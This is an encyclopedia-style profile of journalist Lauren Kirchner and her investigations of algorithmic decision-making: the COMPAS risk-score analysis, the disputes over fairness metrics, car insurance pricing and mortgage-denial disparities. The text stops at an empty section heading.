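# Lauren Kirchner: Her Career and Her Reporting on Algorithms

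## Her career, employers and colleagues

Lauren Kirchner is an American investigative journalist who has written about how governments and companies use algorithms to make decisions about people. These algorithms are fixed procedures, usually software, that turn data about a person into a score, price, match or decision. They produce results such as a risk score that a judge reads before sentencing, or a car insurance premium that depends on the driver's neighborhood. Kirchner covered these algorithms at two nonprofit newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, until July 2022. She now covers product safety for Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests consumer goods.

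Kirchner's best-known work is *Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. She shared the byline with Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and Surya Mattu, and the series of the same name was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting. She also worked on studies of insurance prices and mortgage denials, and reported on DNA software and on the background checks that landlords buy.

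### Education and early reporting

Kirchner studied philosophy at Wesleyan University and earned a master's degree at the Columbia University Graduate School of Journalism. According to ProPublica, she received the Louis Winnick Prize for reporting and a Pulitzer Travel Fellowship at Columbia. She began her career at the Richmond Times-Dispatch, a daily newspaper in Virginia. Her profiles at ProPublica, The Markup and Consumer Reports don't include dates for the degrees or the Richmond job.

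The first firm date in her career is 2010, when the September/October masthead of Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press based at Columbia's journalism school, listed her as an assistant editor. She worked on its News Frontier desk, which covered innovation in the news business, apparently until mid-2011, when an editor's note in the magazine introduced a successor to "Lauren." Much of her writing there was about paywalls, crowdfunding and other ways of paying for journalism. But one article, from March 2011, described an investigation by City Pages, a Minneapolis weekly, into how companies score standardized-test essays, a process that Columbia Journalism Review called "arbitrary and corruptible."

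By October 2013 she was writing for the magazine again, as a freelancer covering digital security. That June, newspapers had begun publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), and reporters were asking how to keep protecting their sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *Coming to terms with 'digital footprints'* (2013) is her account of a panel on that question at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Most of the panelists agreed that reporters had to learn to use encryption, which scrambles a message's contents, and anonymity tools, which hide who is sending it. Siobhan Gorman of The Wall Street Journal doubted that the leaks had changed much, since careful people had been taking precautions for years. Barton Gellman of The Washington Post said that so few people used encryption that using it could draw attention.

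A second panel, which Kirchner covered in Columbia Journalism Review's *Reporting in the post-Snowden era* (2014), led to a more technical article. Janine Gibson, the editor of The Guardian's American edition, told the audience at Columbia that she first heard of the Snowden leak in a Skype call and nearly hung up because she did not trust the line. The following month, Kirchner examined the reason for that distrust in "Why Skype isn't safe for journalists," also in Columbia Journalism Review. Skype advertised that it encrypted calls, but she wrote that nobody outside the company could check how safe it was, because the company kept the code secret. Canadian researchers had found in 2008 that the Chinese government was monitoring text messages on the Chinese version, and the Snowden documents revealed how far the NSA could collect Skype communications. Kirchner listed free alternatives with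 open code. She also included the view of Frank Smyth of the Committee to Protect Journalists, who considered it unsettled whether Skype was safe and thought the answer depended on whom a reporter had to fear.

Kirchner's later work repeatedly dealt with software whose code was secret. The stakes were higher because a defendant, unlike a reporter who distrusts Skype and can switch to another program, cannot choose a different risk score or crime lab.

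Kirchner began covering courts and prisons at Pacific Standard, a magazine that reported on social and behavioral research. In her articles there, most of them short, she took a new study or news event and reported what researchers knew about it. In one, she explained a proposal by mathematicians to map crime hotspots with a "Lévy flight," a random path made of many short steps and a few long jumps. Another covered a Senate bill on sealing criminal records, a subject she returned to years later when she reported on landlords' background checks.

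The piece closest to her later subject is Pacific Standard's *Can Prisons Predict Which Inmates Will Try to Escape?* Prison psychologists had tried for decades to forecast escapes from inmates' histories and test results, with mixed success, and Kirchner went through three attempts to find out what set escapes apart:

- A study from 1977 compared women who had escaped from an Iowa prison, or tried to, with women who had not. The escapees were younger, had longer sentences and more often had a record of juvenile imprisonment or psychiatric treatment. Its researchers conceded that they had looked only at the women and had left out conditions in the prison.
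- A 1983 study of men in Georgia did include those conditions. The factor that went most closely with escapes was the average age of the whole prison population. The next was the share of teachers, case workers and psychologists among the staff.
- Richard Culp of John Jay College of Criminal Justice studied escapes across the country from 1988 to 1998. Age, sentence length and the violence of the crime mattered. Race and gender did not seem to.

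Together, the Iowa and Georgia studies raise a problem for any tool that scores individuals. If part of the cause lies in the institution, a tool that uses only data about the inmate will miss it.

Another of her articles for Pacific Standard reported that police across the United States were more likely to stop nonwhite drivers, and that those stops more often led to frisks, searches and tickets. A difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, is called a disparity. Nearly every argument over her teams' later findings has been about what caused the disparity, and the companies usually had another explanation for it.

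### ProPublica and Julia Angwin's team

Kirchner was writing for ProPublica by 2015, and her title there was senior reporting fellow. ProPublica's *Lauren Kirchner*, an early version of her author page, lists early pieces including explainers on the shrinking Colorado River, a report on the Justice Department's challenges to underfunded public defenders, and an item on how much a smart home can reveal about its residents.

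The same list contains "When Big Data Becomes Bad Data," apparently her first ProPublica article specifically about algorithms. It covered the legal questions that arise when corporations hand business decisions to algorithms. It was published by September 2, 2015, when Benton (2015), in *When Big Data becomes Bad Data*, picked it for a reading list at Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of news.

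In October of that year, she and Mattu reported on Uber's surge pricing, the practice of raising fares when many people want rides at once. Uber argues that higher fares bring more drivers onto the road. Kirchner and Mattu wrote about an analysis that contradicted this argument, according to *Lauren Kirchner*, a list of her work kept by Data & Society, a New York research institute where Mattu was a fellow. Data & Society does not say who carried out the analysis.

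Mattu also belonged to the group around Julia Angwin that produced "Machine Bias," and Data & Society credits him with investigating bias in the risk scores. Angwin, the senior reporter and lead author, had come to ProPublica in 2014 from The Wall Street Journal, where she had led a long series on online tracking. Jeff Larson was the programmer in the partnership. He was data editor in March 2016, when he spoke at a conference covered in *Journalists from ProPublica and NBC discuss the state of data security*. Terry Parris Jr. is one of the five Pulitzer finalists but is not on the byline of the main article.

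It is less clear how these five divided the daily work. The Markup calls them a "team of reporters and programmers" without specifying who did which interviews or calculations. Kirchner has always held reporting titles, and her employers' profiles do not credit her with programming or statistics.

The statistics were still central. To find out whether a disparity has an innocent explanation, an analyst uses statistical control, comparing groups while holding other recorded factors, such as income or prior arrests, equal. Suppose a bank turns down Black applicants more often than white ones. If the gap disappears among applicants with the same income and debts, those factors may account for it. If the gap remains, they cannot fully explain it. An analyst cannot control for a factor missing from the data, and a company can always point to one.

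Alongside the article, Angwin and colleagues published the full data set, a separate account of their analysis, documents from the company that made COMPAS, and examples of sentencing reports that contained risk scores. Readers who suspected that the team had left out something important could add it and run the numbers again. Publishing this material was also a matter of fairness, since reporters who criticize a company for scoring people by a secret formula would find it hard to justify keeping their own calculations secret.

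The four reporters on the "Machine Bias" byline worked together again on the comparison of car insurance premiums that ProPublica published in April 2017. Later that year Angwin, Kirchner and Larson joined Madeleine Varner to investigate whether companies followed their own policies, rather than bias in a formula. Most technology companies had policies against doing business with hate sites, and the team surveyed the most-visited extremist websites to see which companies served them anyway. ProPublica reported that PayPal, Stripe, Newsmax and others were helping to keep more than half of those sites in business. Scroll.in, an Indian news site that republished the investigation, summed it up in *Stories written by Lauren Kirchner* as a possible failure of monitoring, which is a more cautious charge than deliberate support.

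### The Markup

Angwin and Larson left ProPublica in April 2018 to found The Markup, a newsroom covering the effects of technology on society, with Sue Gardner, an executive and former journalist. They planned to base the whole publication on the method Angwin and Larson had used at ProPublica, which was to collect data through public records requests, automated gathering and volunteers, analyze it, and publish it with the story. Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified advertising site Craigslist, gave $20 million, and several foundations gave smaller amounts. Some ProPublica colleagues also joined The Markup.

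The founders fell out before the site launched. In April 2019 Gardner dismissed Angwin as editor-in-chief, and Larson took her place. Gardner and Larson said that Angwin had neglected her executive duties and that hiring and the launch were behind schedule. Angwin told Newmark that Gardner had pushed her out for resisting a turn toward advocacy against technology companies, which Gardner denied. Most of the site's seven journalists resigned in protest. Gardner and Larson had left by late May, and in August Angwin returned as editor-in-chief with much of the original team and a new president, the media lawyer Nabiha Syed. The site began publishing in February 2020.

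The dispute divided two people who had shared bylines with Kirchner on her most important stories, but her own position is unclear. The Markup gives the month she left but not the month she joined, and her profile there does not mention the dispute.

At The Markup, Kirchner covered government and technology, particularly how the use of data in decisions affects vulnerable people. She kept steadily to that beat, and much of the work listed on her author page belongs to two series: "Locked Out," on tenant screening, and "Denied," on mortgage lending. In the mortgage investigation, the site also continued ProPublica's practice of disclosing its methods. It published a second article alongside the main story, labeled "Show Your Work," that explained the analysis.

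One of her last pieces for the site, in 2022, was about Facebook advertisements for "abortion reversal," a treatment that its promoters say can stop a medication abortion after the first of the two drugs. The headline called the procedure "potentially dangerous." The Markup pointed out that Facebook was running the advertisements while facing criticism for limiting posts about medication abortion itself. The article was part of Citizen Browser, the site's project examining what Facebook's algorithms show users.

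Kirchner left The Markup in July 2022. Roush (2022) announced the move on July 30 in *The Markup reporter Kirchner departs*, without giving a reason. Kirchner's views on algorithms are known mainly through her reporting, and a conclusion she published with three or four colleagues is weak evidence of what she personally thinks.

### Consumer Reports

She joined Consumer Reports the same year. She is an investigative reporter on the special projects team whose subjects include dangerous children's products, contaminants in food and threats to drinking water, according to Consumer Reports' *Lauren Kirchner*. In 2026 she wrote about lead in a Black+Decker blender and about safety problems in toddler towers, the raised platforms that let a small child stand at a kitchen counter.

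Her most honored work there so far is a May 12, 2025, article on hair relaxers, or chemical straighteners. She reported that more than 10,000 women were blaming toxic ingredients in these products for their cancer. Consumer Reports entered the article for a National Magazine Award with a February article by Leigh-Ann Jackson, who reported that the organization's tests had found dangerous chemicals in every sample of braiding hair. Both articles were part of a series called "Beauty Justice." *National Magazine Awards 2026 Nominations Announced* (American Society of Magazine Editors, 2026) lists the pair as one of five finalists in Service Journalism. *ASME Announces National Magazine Awards 2026 Winners* (American Society of Magazine Editors, 2026) lists the winner as Wirecutter, The New York Times' product review site, for a guide to data security, a subject Kirchner had covered as a freelancer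 more than a decade earlier.

She has continued to cover hair relaxers, reporting in September 2026 that Arizona was suing L'Oréal over cancer-causing ingredients in the products.

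## The test of a criminal risk score in Florida

ProPublica published "Machine Bias" on May 23, 2016, to fill a gap in the research. In 2014 Eric Holder, then the attorney general, had warned that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts and had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but the commission did not. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 American scoring methods with a colleague, told the reporters that she could find no substantial set of studies on racial bias in the scores, so Angwin and colleagues tested one of the scores themselves.

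They chose COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 (the lowest risk) to 10. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant). The score is based on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. The questions cover, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends use illegal drugs, but none is about race.

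COMPAS is proprietary software. Its owner, Northpointe, told ProPublica that education and employment were among the factors in the scores but kept the calculations secret. The reporters therefore compared the scores with what people did afterward.

### Building the data set

The four reporters also share the byline on ProPublica's methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They picked Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, because it is a large county that uses COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. In response to a public records request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The team set aside scores from parole, probation and other stages, leaving 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage.

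To find out who had reoffended, the team downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated through April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website. It matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelled names and mistyped dates produced some wrong matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the team found an error rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. It also collected jail and prison records to account for time people spent locked up.

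Reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, the period that Northpointe's guide gives for the score. Traffic tickets, missed court dates and charges for older crimes did not count. But an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, as Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She cites FBI figures showing that police clear 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some people counted as not reoffending probably did, and if police catch offenders of one race more often, comparisons between races may be misleading.

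### The central result

Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" group, because the company's guide tells agencies that both draw more interest from supervisors than low scores do. The comparison covered 7,214 people, among them 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
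|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had been rated higher risk, was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants low risk.

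The positive predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk who did reoffend. It was 63 percent for Black defendants (1,369 out of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 out of 854). By this measure, a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Angwin and colleagues reported this similarity in the main article, but they based their case on the unequal error rates.

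The separate score for violent crime did much worse. Only 20 percent of the people it marked as higher risk were later charged with a violent crime.

Black defendants in Broward had longer records and were younger on average, which might have explained their higher scores. To check, ProPublica analyzed 6,172 defendants using logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. The analysis controlled for age group, sex, number of prior offenses, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the defendant later reoffended. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

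That percentage applies to one kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no later arrest. By the published coefficients, he has about an 18 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. With ten prior offenses, the chances would be 76 and 84 percent, a much smaller relative difference.

The regression also does not prove that COMPAS penalizes race itself. The COMPAS questionnaire covers jobs, schooling, drug use and family, and ProPublica could not control for any of these. Brennan told the reporters that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

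### The people behind the scores

The article opens with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who, with a friend, briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter that police valued at $80 in total. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, got a 3 after shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. The article also compares two men arrested for drug possession. Dylan Fugett, who is white, got a 3 and was later arrested three more times on drug charges, while Bernard Parker, who is Black, got a 10 and was not arrested again.

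The reporters chose pairs in which the score's errors fit their finding. The table also contains hundreds of opposite cases, including 349 white defendants who got a higher-risk rating and did not reoffend. The pairs illustrate the errors, but readers can't tell from them how common the errors are.

Other cases provided evidence, which the data lacked, that a score could change a sentence. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. Judge James Babler saw Zilly's scores, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. Brennan later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given in the first place without the score.

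Evidence of such an effect in Broward is thinner. The county adopted the scores in 2008 for pretrial hearings, to relieve its crowded jails, and does not use them at sentencing. Judge John Hurley raised bond for Borden and her friend from a recommended $0 to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. He could not recall whether the scores had influenced him, and said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. ProPublica found that people with higher scores stayed in jail slightly longer before trial, but conceded that the reason might be that they were too poor to pay bond.

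### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which is what the predictive value measures. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and nobody can identify them in advance. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the company's scales are equally accurate for both races when the correct statistics are used.

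In September 2016, three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is unbiased if the same score predicts the same outcome regardless of a person's group. They reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. Among people with low ratings, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium ratings, and 73 and 75 percent for high ones. Adding race to a person's score, age and sex did not significantly improve their prediction of a new arrest.

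They also complained that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial. That is a fair point about the tool's design, but Broward was giving the scores to judges at pretrial hearings, so any errors affected defendants there. A stronger complaint was that ProPublica had concluded that the score worked differently for the two races based partly on a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000.

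The objection to combining medium and high scores gives less support to Flores and colleagues' case. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the first rate was now nearly three times the second.

The three researchers thought risk scores could help reduce imprisonment, and worried that bad publicity might prevent this. As an example, they quoted a follow-up article by Kirchner in which David Patton, who chaired the federal defenders' legislative committee, said nobody knew whether a new tool for prisoners would repeat the racial biases of current ones. The researchers did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing.

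### Why both sides' numbers can be right

In the table, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. These shares are called base rates. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a tool with equal predictive values cannot also have equal error rates of both kinds. Her formula is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated low risk. With the numbers from the table:

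- Black defendants: 1,901/1,795 × 805/1,369 × 1,369/1,901 = 805/1,795, or 45 percent.
- White defendants: 966/1,488 × 349/505 × 505/966 = 349/1,488, or 23 percent.

Everything cancels except the false positive rate, so the formula is true of any such table, whatever tool produced it. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent) for each group as it had for all 7,214 people, the base rates alone would still have produced false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white ones. That difference is most of the gap ProPublica found.

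A predictor that made no errors would avoid this problem, but any real one involves a trade-off. If COMPAS had the same predictive value for Black defendants as for white defendants (59 percent) and the same false positive rate, it would have to rate about 70 percent of Black reoffenders low risk, compared with 28 percent now. The alternative is to let the predictive values differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice.

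Chouldechova also calculated how the unequal errors could affect jail time. If everyone rated higher risk spent an extra year in jail, the average extra time for people who would not have reoffended would be their false positive rate times a year. In Broward, that average would be about 11 weeks longer for Black defendants than for white ones. So a score can satisfy Northpointe's definition of fairness and still lead to harsher treatment of Black people who would not reoffend. She did not conclude that courts should abandon risk scores, because research generally finds them more accurate than professional judgment.

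The remaining dispute is about values. People will side with Northpointe if they care most about whether a rating means the same thing for everyone, and with ProPublica if they care most about a harmless person's risk of being labeled dangerous.

### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica stood by its findings. It agreed with the company that a larger share of Black defendants would be expected in the higher-risk group, because they were arrested again at a higher rate, but it argued that COMPAS overstated the difference. The tool put 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants in that group, while 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia, told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

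The same article wrongly describes the 45 and 23 percent as the shares of *higher-risk* defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. Those shares were 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, so on that measure the tool was wrong slightly less often about Black defendants.

ProPublica made a similar mistake in a longer, technical reply. It calculated that a higher-risk rating multiplies the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But the table shows that 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants. The rating raises the odds more for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

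The reply was sounder on other points. In it, ProPublica noted that the racial gap in false positives grew when only high scores counted, and admitted that four of the 10,985 people in one analysis had overlapping records, which did not change the result. ProPublica later reported on the new mathematical research and told readers that the disparity it had found was an inevitable result of the test's design.

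### An error in the data

Because the team had published its files, they became a standard test case for research on fairness in algorithms. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists all four reporters, including Kirchner, as the files' creators. The files contained a mistake that apparently went unnoticed for three years.

Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, found an error in ProPublica's data by plotting the dates on which people had been scored. He did the work independently of his job and reported it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). ProPublica's records stopped on April 1, 2016, so anyone scored after April 1, 2014, had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out. The team left out those who had not reoffended but kept 998 people who had, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent.

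| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect that group. The false negative rates barely change either, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

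The correction lowers the share of people rated higher risk who reoffended from the 61 percent ProPublica had reported to 52 percent, so the mistake had made COMPAS look better than it was. It also widens the gap between the races on the company's preferred measure from four points to six. Northpointe used the same flawed files in its rebuttal, as did Flores and colleagues in theirs, and neither caught the error.

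### The objection about secrecy

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue that the debate over fairness measures distracts from a more basic problem, that nobody outside Northpointe can check the COMPAS formula. The three Duke University researchers tried to reconstruct part of it. The company's documents describe a score that falls in a straight line as age rises, but in the Broward data the lowest scores at each age follow a bent line that is steepest among the young. After subtracting this age effect, the researchers found that knowing a defendant's race barely helped predict the rest of the score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

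The researchers who reconstructed the score say ProPublica's regression went wrong by assuming a straight-line effect of age. This is not quite right, because ProPublica's published model sorts people into three age groups. The groups are coarse, however, so an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old count as the same. The reconstruction is also limited, because the researchers had none of the questionnaire's answers about work, education or drug use, and they could not explain much of what remained of the score.

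Their simplest test used a made-up rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, whose median age in the data was 27, than for white defendants, whose median age was 33. COMPAS had a gap about twice that size. Unlike COMPAS, the made-up rule is open, so anyone can see where its gap comes from and argue about whether using age is fair.

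Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found people with long, violent records and the lowest possible score for violence, including one with 28 prior charges, 11 of them for armed robbery. "Machine Bias" had described a similar case, that of James Rivelli, who had served five years in prison and was surprised to get a low score of 3. Outsiders cannot tell whether such scores come from a typing error, a missing record, or the formula itself. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner denied parole, found an error on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had affected his score.

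The Duke researchers would replace COMPAS with simple published rules based on age and past crimes, which they say predict just as well. They and ProPublica largely agree on openness. Angwin and colleagues had quoted Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who wanted risk scores kept out of court unless both sides could see all the data behind them.

### Honors

The series was a Pulitzer Prize finalist in 2017, and the citation praised the team for making the abstract world of algorithms tangible. The series was also a finalist in that year's Online Journalism Awards.

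## Comparisons of insurance prices and mortgage denials

ProPublica could test COMPAS because court records showed what each defendant did after getting a score. Car insurers and mortgage lenders also use proprietary software, but no public record shows what an individual driver cost an insurer, or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan. Kirchner and her colleagues therefore compared groups, asking whether drivers in neighborhoods with similar accident costs paid similar premiums, and whether mortgage applicants with similar finances got the same decision from lenders.

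### Car insurance premiums in four states

Insurers base premiums partly on where a customer keeps the car. For decades, safe drivers in minority neighborhoods had paid more than safe drivers elsewhere, and insurers attributed this to a higher risk of accidents. Angwin, Larson, Kirchner and Mattu tested that explanation in *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, which ProPublica and Consumer Reports published in April 2017.

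The team used payouts on claims as the measure of risk. Most states prohibit "unfairly discriminatory" rates, meaning price differences that do not reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. If two neighborhoods cost insurers the same amount per car, a higher premium in one needs some other justification. The team requested payout figures by zip code from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided them.

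ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* gives the formula:

Average loss = dollars paid out for liability claims in a zip code ÷ number of cars insured there

Liability insurance covers injuries and damage that a driver causes to other people, and most states require it. The reporters got the premiums from a company that sells price quotes. To keep the driver constant, they used quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry.

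For each insurer, they fitted one curve relating premiums to average loss in minority zip codes and another for the remaining zip codes. They then divided the average predicted premium in minority zip codes by the average in the others. This calculation included only zip codes with losses above $250 per car ($200 in Illinois), a range in which the two groups had similar average losses.

| State | Companies analyzed | Charging over 10 percent more in minority zip codes |
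|---|---|---|
| California | 21 | 8 |
| Illinois | 34 | 33 |
| Missouri | 25 | 21 |
| Texas | 18 | 9 |

According to the article's summary, insurers including Allstate, Geico and Liberty Mutual charged "as much as 30 percent" more in minority zip codes in some cases. In the full results, the difference was much larger for a few companies, including one small Illinois insurer that charged about twice as much. Outside Illinois, the disparities appeared only in the riskiest areas.

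Much of the price disparity in Illinois is between Chicago, which has a third of the state's minority neighborhoods, and the rest of the state. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge a single price for bodily injury coverage throughout the city, and many insurers charge everyone there more than people elsewhere in Illinois. When the reporters compared only Chicago zip codes, 8 of the 34 companies charged over 10 percent more in minority areas, and State Farm's 19 percent disparity disappeared.

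For California, the reporters used the state's list of "underserved" zip codes. These have large minority populations, but they are also poorer and have more uninsured drivers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of race from that of poverty.

The article opens with two Geico customers in Chicago. Otis Nash, a security guard in a mostly minority zip code, paid $190.69 a month. Ryan Hedges, an advertising executive in a largely white one, paid $54.67. Insurers had paid out 20 percent less per car in Nash's area, but the two men also differed in age, car and coverage. Geico quoted the imaginary teacher $409 a year in Nash's neighborhood, 21 percent more than the $338 it quoted in Hedges's.

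The reporters could not establish why the disparities existed. They suggested that old practices might have survived, or that the formulas might unintentionally favor white areas. In California, for example, insurers may group thinly populated rural zip codes, which tend to be whiter. The grouping often assigns these areas a lower risk than the state's accident data would. In that case, the disparity would come from undercharging white areas.

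### The insurers' and regulators' objections

Trade groups rejected the findings. David Snyder, a vice president of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, pointed out in the group's *Insurance Premiums are Based on Risk of Loss* that insurers never collect a customer's race. But a formula can produce a racial disparity without using race, as the dispute over COMPAS had shown.

A better objection was that the study compared payouts for every driver in a zip code with the premium for one careful driver, a teacher. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, complained more generally that the reporters had not made a like-for-like comparison, in the Insurance Journal column *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). Critics quoted by Insurance Journal (2017) called the use of one driver the study's fundamental flaw.

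The team repeated the analysis with 44 kinds of driver and got similar results, so the teacher was not an unusual case. But the payouts still depend on who lives in each place and how much coverage they buy. California capped its payout figures at the level of a minimum policy, while the other three states did not. If people in whiter, richer areas buy higher limits, as Hedges did, larger payouts will make those areas look riskier than they are for the teacher, which would exaggerate the disparity. California had the smallest share of companies above the 10 percent mark, but it also regulates insurers most strictly.

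California's insurance department objected that one company's losses in a zip code may differ a lot from the industry average. Illinois's department called the method "incomplete." The reporters conceded that an insurer might have private data justifying its prices, but thought such differences were unlikely to consistently work against minority neighborhoods.

The reporters could check this for one insurer, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a 2015 California filing. When they used those losses instead of the state's, the disparity at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied rose from 14 to 21 percent. This supports the reporters' finding, but it covers one company. The correlation between Nationwide's losses and the state's was only 0.43, so the state averages accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in Nationwide's losses.

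The curves also fit the data loosely. In Illinois's minority zip codes, average loss explained only 6 percent of the variation in one Allstate company's premiums. The reporters took low figures like this as a sign that premiums have little to do with risk, but the figures could also mean that average loss is a poor guide to what an insurer expects to pay.

Only insurers' own loss data could settle the question. In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), the two newsrooms noted that they had given the institute and its consultants all their data and code, and invited insurers to release their losses by zip code. Insurers had resisted such disclosure before. When consumer advocate Birny Birnbaum published a 1997 report using company data obtained from the Texas insurance department, insurers sued him and the department, and a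 judge ruled for the insurers.

In 2017, California and Illinois regulators disputed the study, Texas regulators promised to review it, and Missouri regulators did not respond. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024), published after Kirchner left, still lacked insurers' loss histories and treated them as beyond the scope of its analysis.

### The mortgage study

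Kirchner's next large comparison of this kind was with Emmanuel Martinez, a data journalist at The Markup. In 2018 Martinez had reported that lenders in Philadelphia were nearly three times as likely to turn down a Black applicant as a white applicant with similar finances. Lenders replied that he had left out three things they consider:

- The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments.
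- The combined loan-to-value ratio is the total borrowed against a property as a share of its value.
- The credit score predicts repayment from a person's borrowing history.

None of these was public at the time. The government later began releasing the two ratios, and Martinez and Kirchner used them in The Markup's *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), the main article in the "Denied" series. The Markup credits Martinez with the statistical work, which took more than a year and included over 150 regressions.

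The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most lenders to report their mortgage applications. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) started with more than 17 million of these records for 2019. The analysis kept only applications for conventional loans, which the government does not insure, to buy a home the applicant would live in. It also excluded withdrawn applications and approved loans that the applicant declined. That left 2,433,071 applications that ended in a loan or a denial.

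His logistic regression had 17 variables. Five described the applicants (race, sex, age, income and whether there was a co-applicant), and seven described the loan (its size and length, the property's value, the two newly public ratios, and which credit-scoring model and underwriting software the lender used). The other five were the lender's type and size, the neighborhood's income and white population, and the size of the metropolitan area. Because race is one of the 17, the comparison between races holds the other 16 constant, though The Markup described it as holding 17 factors steady.

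Lenders were more likely to deny applicants of color than similar white applicants: 40 percent more likely for Latino applicants, 50 percent for Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, 70 percent for Native American applicants and 80 percent for Black applicants. The disparities remained after accounting for the new ratios.

### Odds and probabilities

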